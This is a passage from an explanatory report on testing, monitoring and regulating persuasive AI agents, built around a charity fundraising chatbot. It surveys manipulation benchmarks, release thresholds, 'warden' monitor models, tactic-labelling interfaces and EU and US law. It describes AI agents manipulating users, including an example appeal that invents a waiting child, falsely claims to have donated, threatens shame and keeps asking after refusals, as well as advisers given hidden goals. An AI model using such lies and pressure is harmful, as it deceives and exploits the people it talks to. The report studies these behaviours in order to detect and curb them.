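These are correlations, and as with guilt in PersuasionForGood, the model may have used a cue because the person was already resisting. Some of the links may also be due to chance, because the researchers didn't adjust for how many they tested. A better experiment would be to instruct the agent to use guilt in a randomly chosen half of its conversations and compare the results, though an operator would need a good reason to do that to people.

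Even with these doubts, a fundraiser that screened only for guilt and fear would be ignoring the cues that went with more influence.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so builders will want to use cheaper tests as well.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PersuSafety, a benchmark of unethical persuasion | Whether a model refuses unethical tasks, and which tactics it uses when it doesn't | A request to raise money for children gives the model nothing to refuse |
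| DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative design | Sycophancy, sneaking and attempts to keep users talking, in replies to single prompts | What the agent does after a second or third refusal |
| Willingness to persuade people towards harm | Whether a model will argue for extremism, for example | How it argues for a good cause |
| Simulated persuadees | How often cues appear in long conversations | How real people would react |
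| Asking a model to predict changes in belief | Which conversations probably moved people | Most of the differences between people |

Tests of a model's willingness to manipulate can be broad. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. But a model that refuses to recruit extremists might still use guilt to pressure donors.

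For a charity, the most useful of these tests uses simulated persuadees, who can refuse, hesitate or ask questions in thousands of conversations without risk to real people. Akbulut and colleagues created personas with high or low expertise and high or low resistance. With these personas, the model used cues in 64.5% of its messages when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how simulated and real people behave in conversation.

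The simulation did rank the prompts correctly, so a builder can use it to compare two versions of an agent but shouldn't treat the simulated rate as a forecast.

Language models can also try to predict how far each conversation moved someone. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the models' predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted changes that were too large, and others too small. The predictions were still better than counts of manipulative tactics, which didn't track changes in belief at all in the same study, but they can't replace asking people.

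It makes sense to reject bad versions of the agent with cheaper tests first, and run the human study only on the version the operator hopes to release.

### Would the effect survive the facts?

An efficacy study counts a donation the same way whether the donor understood what the charity does or felt cornered. To find out which is happening, an agent's builder could give people what manipulation would have taken away, such as missing facts or time to think, and see how much of the effect remains. Several existing experiments come close to this.

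| What people get | Closest experiment | How much of the effect remained | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people the chatbot's aim and instructions before the chat | About half | A warning can make people doubt true claims too |
| Correction of errors | Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut each false claim about a conspiracy theory | None, and belief fell below its starting level | The second AI was persuasive itself |
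| A delay | Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later | About 15% | People forget good reasons as well as bad ones |

None of these results measures what percentage of an effect came from manipulation. If an honest lecture also lost 85% of its effect after several months, we could not use the fading to tell whether someone had been manipulated. Correcting errors can't detect a guilt trip either, because a guilt trip may not contain any errors.

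Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment is closest to what a charity needs. Few people gave up their book for money after learning about the promotion. Either most of them truly wanted the book, or people tend to stick with a choice they have made.

A charity could separate these explanations by adding a control group. After the chat, everyone would see a private screen where they could change their gift. A random half, the control group, would see only that option. The others would also see the charity's main figures, the agent's instructions, corrections of anything false or misleading the agent had said, and a reminder that their pay was safe.

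Suppose the average gift was 50 pence in both groups, then falls to 48 pence among people who see only the offer and to 41 pence among those who also see the facts. Second thoughts alone would explain 2 pence of the 9-pence fall in the second group, and the other 7 pence would have depended on the agent's omissions, errors or pressure.

To check whether the facts alone put people off giving, the charity could repeat the test with an honest leaflet in place of the agent. If gifts prompted by the leaflet also fall by 7 pence, the agent's methods probably didn't cause the drop.

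This test needs a fairly large sample. A common rule of thumb for group size is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². If gifts have a standard deviation of 40 pence, detecting a difference of 7 pence takes about 520 people per group, and detecting 3 pence takes more than 2,800.

Passing wouldn't prove the agent was harmless. Someone who gave out of shame may be too ashamed to take the money back, even on a private screen. To check for this pressure, the operator could let a random half of people decide in private from the start and tell them the agent will never see the amount. The private box in PersuasionForGood worked a little like this.

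### Setting a threshold for release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in severe harm. The company still calls this level exploratory, and the definition gives no number for "substantially".

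If a model reaches an earlier alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. The company can publicly release a model at the critical level only after an internal body decides that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

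Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in a British study with 610 participants. Of these, 421 talked to an AI that was instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative tactics, and 189 read flashcards instead. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. The results were far below the alert threshold, so the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the critical level.

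That comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% would be about 7 percentage points.

The company relies mainly on efficacy because its framework deals with severe outcomes, so a model can become more manipulative in style and still pass. That may be reasonable for a rule about large-scale harm, but a charity using the model learns very little from a pass about whether the model will guilt-trip someone over 30 cents.

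Other developers draw the line differently. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most of the 18 models it considered in a yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. It counted a significant shift in opinion as success, so a model that persuaded people with good evidence could also be placed in the yellow zone. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses.

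OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead deal with the problem through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI revises the framework from time to time, so an operator should check the current version and the model's safety documents before assuming that anyone has tested the model for manipulation.

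The charity needs a stricter threshold of its own, which it should write down before seeing any results. It could reasonably require that reviewers find no manipulative cues in 300 randomly chosen conversations. If 1% of all conversations contained a cue, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of cues, they need to read about 375 conversations for the same confidence.

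The operator should apply this rule separately to people who hesitate, people who refuse and people who mention money trouble or grief, because an overall average can hide manipulation aimed at one group. It should also set a limit on how far gifts may fall when donors see the full facts. If the agent fails either test, the builder should change it and test it on new conversations, because repeatedly revising it against the same 300 would eventually produce an agent that passes only on those.

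## Safeguards and legal limits once the agent is in use

Release tests cover one goal, one system prompt and one version of the model, and any of these can change a week later. For example, a fundraising manager who is behind on the monthly target might add "try harder with people who hesitate" to the prompt without thinking to test the agent again. The operator should treat the agent as new, and repeat the tests, whenever someone changes the goal, the prompt, the model or the facts the agent works from.

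Long conversations are a risk because agents tend to be tested in short ones. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments lasted about six and a half turns, and a model may follow its instructions less reliably after fifty. The charity agent can end the chat after ten replies, since an honest request for part of $2 doesn't take longer. A stop-smoking agent can't stop that early, so its operator needs to test it in conversations as long as the real ones.

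A rule that works within each conversation can fail when contact is repeated. Someone who refuses on Monday may do another paid task on Thursday and meet the agent again, so the record of the refusal has to be linked to the person rather than to the chat.

### What to log, and when to stop the agent

| What to log | What it can reveal | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, model version and fact sheet in use, and who last changed them | An agent that nobody has tested | Take it offline until it passes |
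| Every refusal, and the agent's next message | Persistence after a refusal | End that chat automatically, and pause the agent if it happens again |
| The amounts the agent asked for and the person gave | Requests that creep upwards | Read a sample of the chats |
| Cancelled gifts, refund requests and complaints | Regret | Pause the agent if they far exceed the rate for a plain form |
| Chats where the agent should have stopped because of grief, debt, crisis or age | Pressure on vulnerable people | Have a person read all of them |
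| Warnings from automated monitors, and what reviewers decided about them | Missed manipulation and false alarms | Adjust the monitor |

The operator can set the threshold for refunds with a simple calculation. Suppose 3% of people who give through a plain form later cancel. At that rate, about 15 of 500 people who gave through the agent would cancel, and the chance of 27 or more cancelling would be under 1%. If cancellations reach 27, the operator should pause the agent and read those conversations.

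Refund rates will still miss a lot of manipulation, since few people bother to reclaim 30 cents. A low rate is also no evidence of good conduct if the cancel button is hard to find. A better warning sign is an agent that keeps pushing after the user refuses, because this is visible in the transcript immediately.

The logs will record bereavements, illnesses and debts, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule. The fundraising team shouldn't be able to search them for appeals that work on unhappy people.

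### A second model that warns the user

A monitor can also directly help the person being persuaded. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second language model that reads the conversation after each turn and can send the user a private warning. This "warden" can't see the other model's private reasoning or block its messages.

In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which business strategy to pitch, which fund to invest in, and which computer files to share. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal. Half the participants had a warden, which ran on a weaker model than the adviser.

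| | No warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| People: manipulative adviser got its way | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| People: good decisions with an honest adviser | – | 8.6 points lower |
| Simulated users: manipulative agent got its way | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Simulated users: good decisions with an honest agent | – | 14.8 points lower |

The protection was largest for the investment decision, at 45 points. For hiring it was 19 points, which could be chance.

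False alarms matter just as much. In one investment chat, the warden flagged an honest adviser for "consistently emphasizing" the fund with the best expected return. In the hiring task, it often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' weaknesses as steering. Some false alarms did little damage, because people who became wary of sharing a folder usually offered to send the specific file instead.

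Whether a warden helps overall depends on how many advisers are manipulative. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it breaks even when:

**share manipulative × 35.0 = share honest × 8.6**

The warden breaks even when about 20% of conversations are manipulative. Below that, it spoils more good decisions than it saves. The simulated results put the break-even point at about 40%. If giving in to manipulation is five times as bad as rejecting good advice, the 20% break-even point falls to about 5%. These figures are rough because the study was small and its false-alarm result was exploratory.

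Someone using an unknown sales chatbot might well want a warden, a monitor that warns them about manipulation. But for a charity agent that has passed strict tests, warnings to users would probably discourage more gifts obtained honestly than gifts obtained by manipulation. The operator could instead send the warnings to its own reviewers, so that a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of staff time. Like the judge in the release tests, the monitor would need the charity's facts.

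Better-designed warnings could reduce the problem. In the simulations, high-risk warnings were more than twice as common with manipulative agents as with honest ones, but medium-risk warnings were more common with honest agents. Showing people only the high-risk warnings might avoid many false alarms, though Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test this. Explanations seem worth keeping, since the manipulators' success rate was 23 points lower when the simulated user got a full explanation instead of just a risk notice.

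### An interface that labels tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests a more visible kind of help. After the agent's third reply, a notice tells the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags mark replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary shows a running count for the whole conversation.

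The researchers had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it. The reduction is large, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the interface caused it. The opening notice alone may have caused much of it.

The experiment also had no honest agent, so it doesn't show how often the interface would turn people against good advice. The labels were unusually reliable too, because they came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers tried labelling replies from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. A company that wanted to sell such labels for other companies' chatbots would first need a reliable way to do this.

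An operator has access to its own agent's plan. If the operator can see that the next message will be a guilt trip, it should block the message rather than send it with a tag.

Even with the labels, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. The researchers argue that the agent itself should change course when someone refuses or asks for balance, for example by dropping its goal or handing over to another agent. The charity agent's ban on asking again is a simple version of this.

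### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
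3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

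The second condition can be met without anyone intending the manipulation, for example when a system learned it through reinforcement learning. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. An ordinary factual error by a language model may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but the Commission is stricter about sensitive areas such as health.

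Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Serious debt or temporary unemployment may count as such a situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, and the same reasoning probably excludes grief. Exploiting either could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

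The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about the system's objectives, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Commission adds that it aligns the interests of both parties, which poorly describes a request for money that goes to someone else. But failing to match this description doesn't make a message illegal, because the ban applies only when all its conditions are met.

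### The manipulative appeal under the EU test

In the manipulative version of the charity appeal, the agent flattered the person, invented a waiting child, warned that they would hate themselves if they kept the whole $2, and claimed to have donated.

| Condition | The appeal | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | The charity runs the agent | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | It tells two lies and threatens shame | Almost certainly |
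| Material distortion | Some people probably give only because of the lies | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Each person loses at most $2 | Almost certainly not |

The appeal is manipulative, but Article 5 almost certainly doesn't ban it. The ban requires a harmful outcome as well as harm to the person's reasoning, and nearly all the harm here is to the reasoning.

Repeating it 100,000 times probably wouldn't change the answer. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to the harm, but says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. The result could change if the agent used the same lines to get a pensioner's savings, or if shame pushed someone already in crisis towards self-harm.

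Whether the ban applies depends heavily on harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Under most of the philosophical accounts, that would still be manipulation, at least if the smokers hadn't agreed to it.

Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Penalties that large make a narrow ban defensible, but an operator can't assume that its agent behaves well just because its conduct isn't prohibited.

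### The duty to disclose

The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) does not depend on harm. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July 2026 change to the Act postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the chatbot duty in place. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller businesses.

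William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* reports that the Commission's guidelines also require AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The opening message suggested for the charity agent makes both disclosures. Article 50(1) itself doesn't require the agent to say that it's trying to persuade.

### Consumer law and US rules

EU consumer law is stricter than the AI Act in that it has no threshold of significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. A company that used something like the 97-cent statistic to sell a product could therefore break the law without stating anything false.

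However, the directive covers businesses dealing with consumers. It may not apply to a pure request for a donation, because the donor is not buying anything, but it would probably cover a charity shop's sales chatbot. National rules on fundraising and fraud may fill some of the gap.

In 2003, the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* that states can bring fraud claims against fundraisers who deliberately mislead donors about how their gifts will be used. For a charity, a misleading statistic may therefore carry more legal risk than an open guilt trip.

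Recent state laws on chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and particular kinds of product. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, in some cases repeatedly, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Utah restricts advertising by mental health chatbots, including advertisements chosen or tailored using what a user has typed. That comes close to banning advertisements that target users' weaknesses, but it covers only one kind of chatbot. An older California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it doesn't mention donations.

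### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein proposes a more general protection, a right not to be manipulated. He compares some manipulation to theft because it can take people's money or time without their real consent. Such a right could cover the charity appeal even though the loss is only $2.

The usual objection to outlawing manipulation is that the term is too vague to enforce. Judges would face the same disagreements over its meaning as philosophers, and a charity couldn't tell in advance whether a moving but truthful story was legal. Cautious operators might drop honest emotional appeals, and bold ones might argue about definitions in court. Sunstein accepts much of this and suggests that lawmakers start by banning specific practices, such as hidden fees.

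That seems the better approach for persuasive agents too. A law could forbid an AI from claiming to have donated, inventing a deadline or asking again after a clear refusal. An inspector could check each of these against the logs without defining manipulation. The open guilt trip would be much harder to ban by law, so for now it's mostly up to operators to prevent it.
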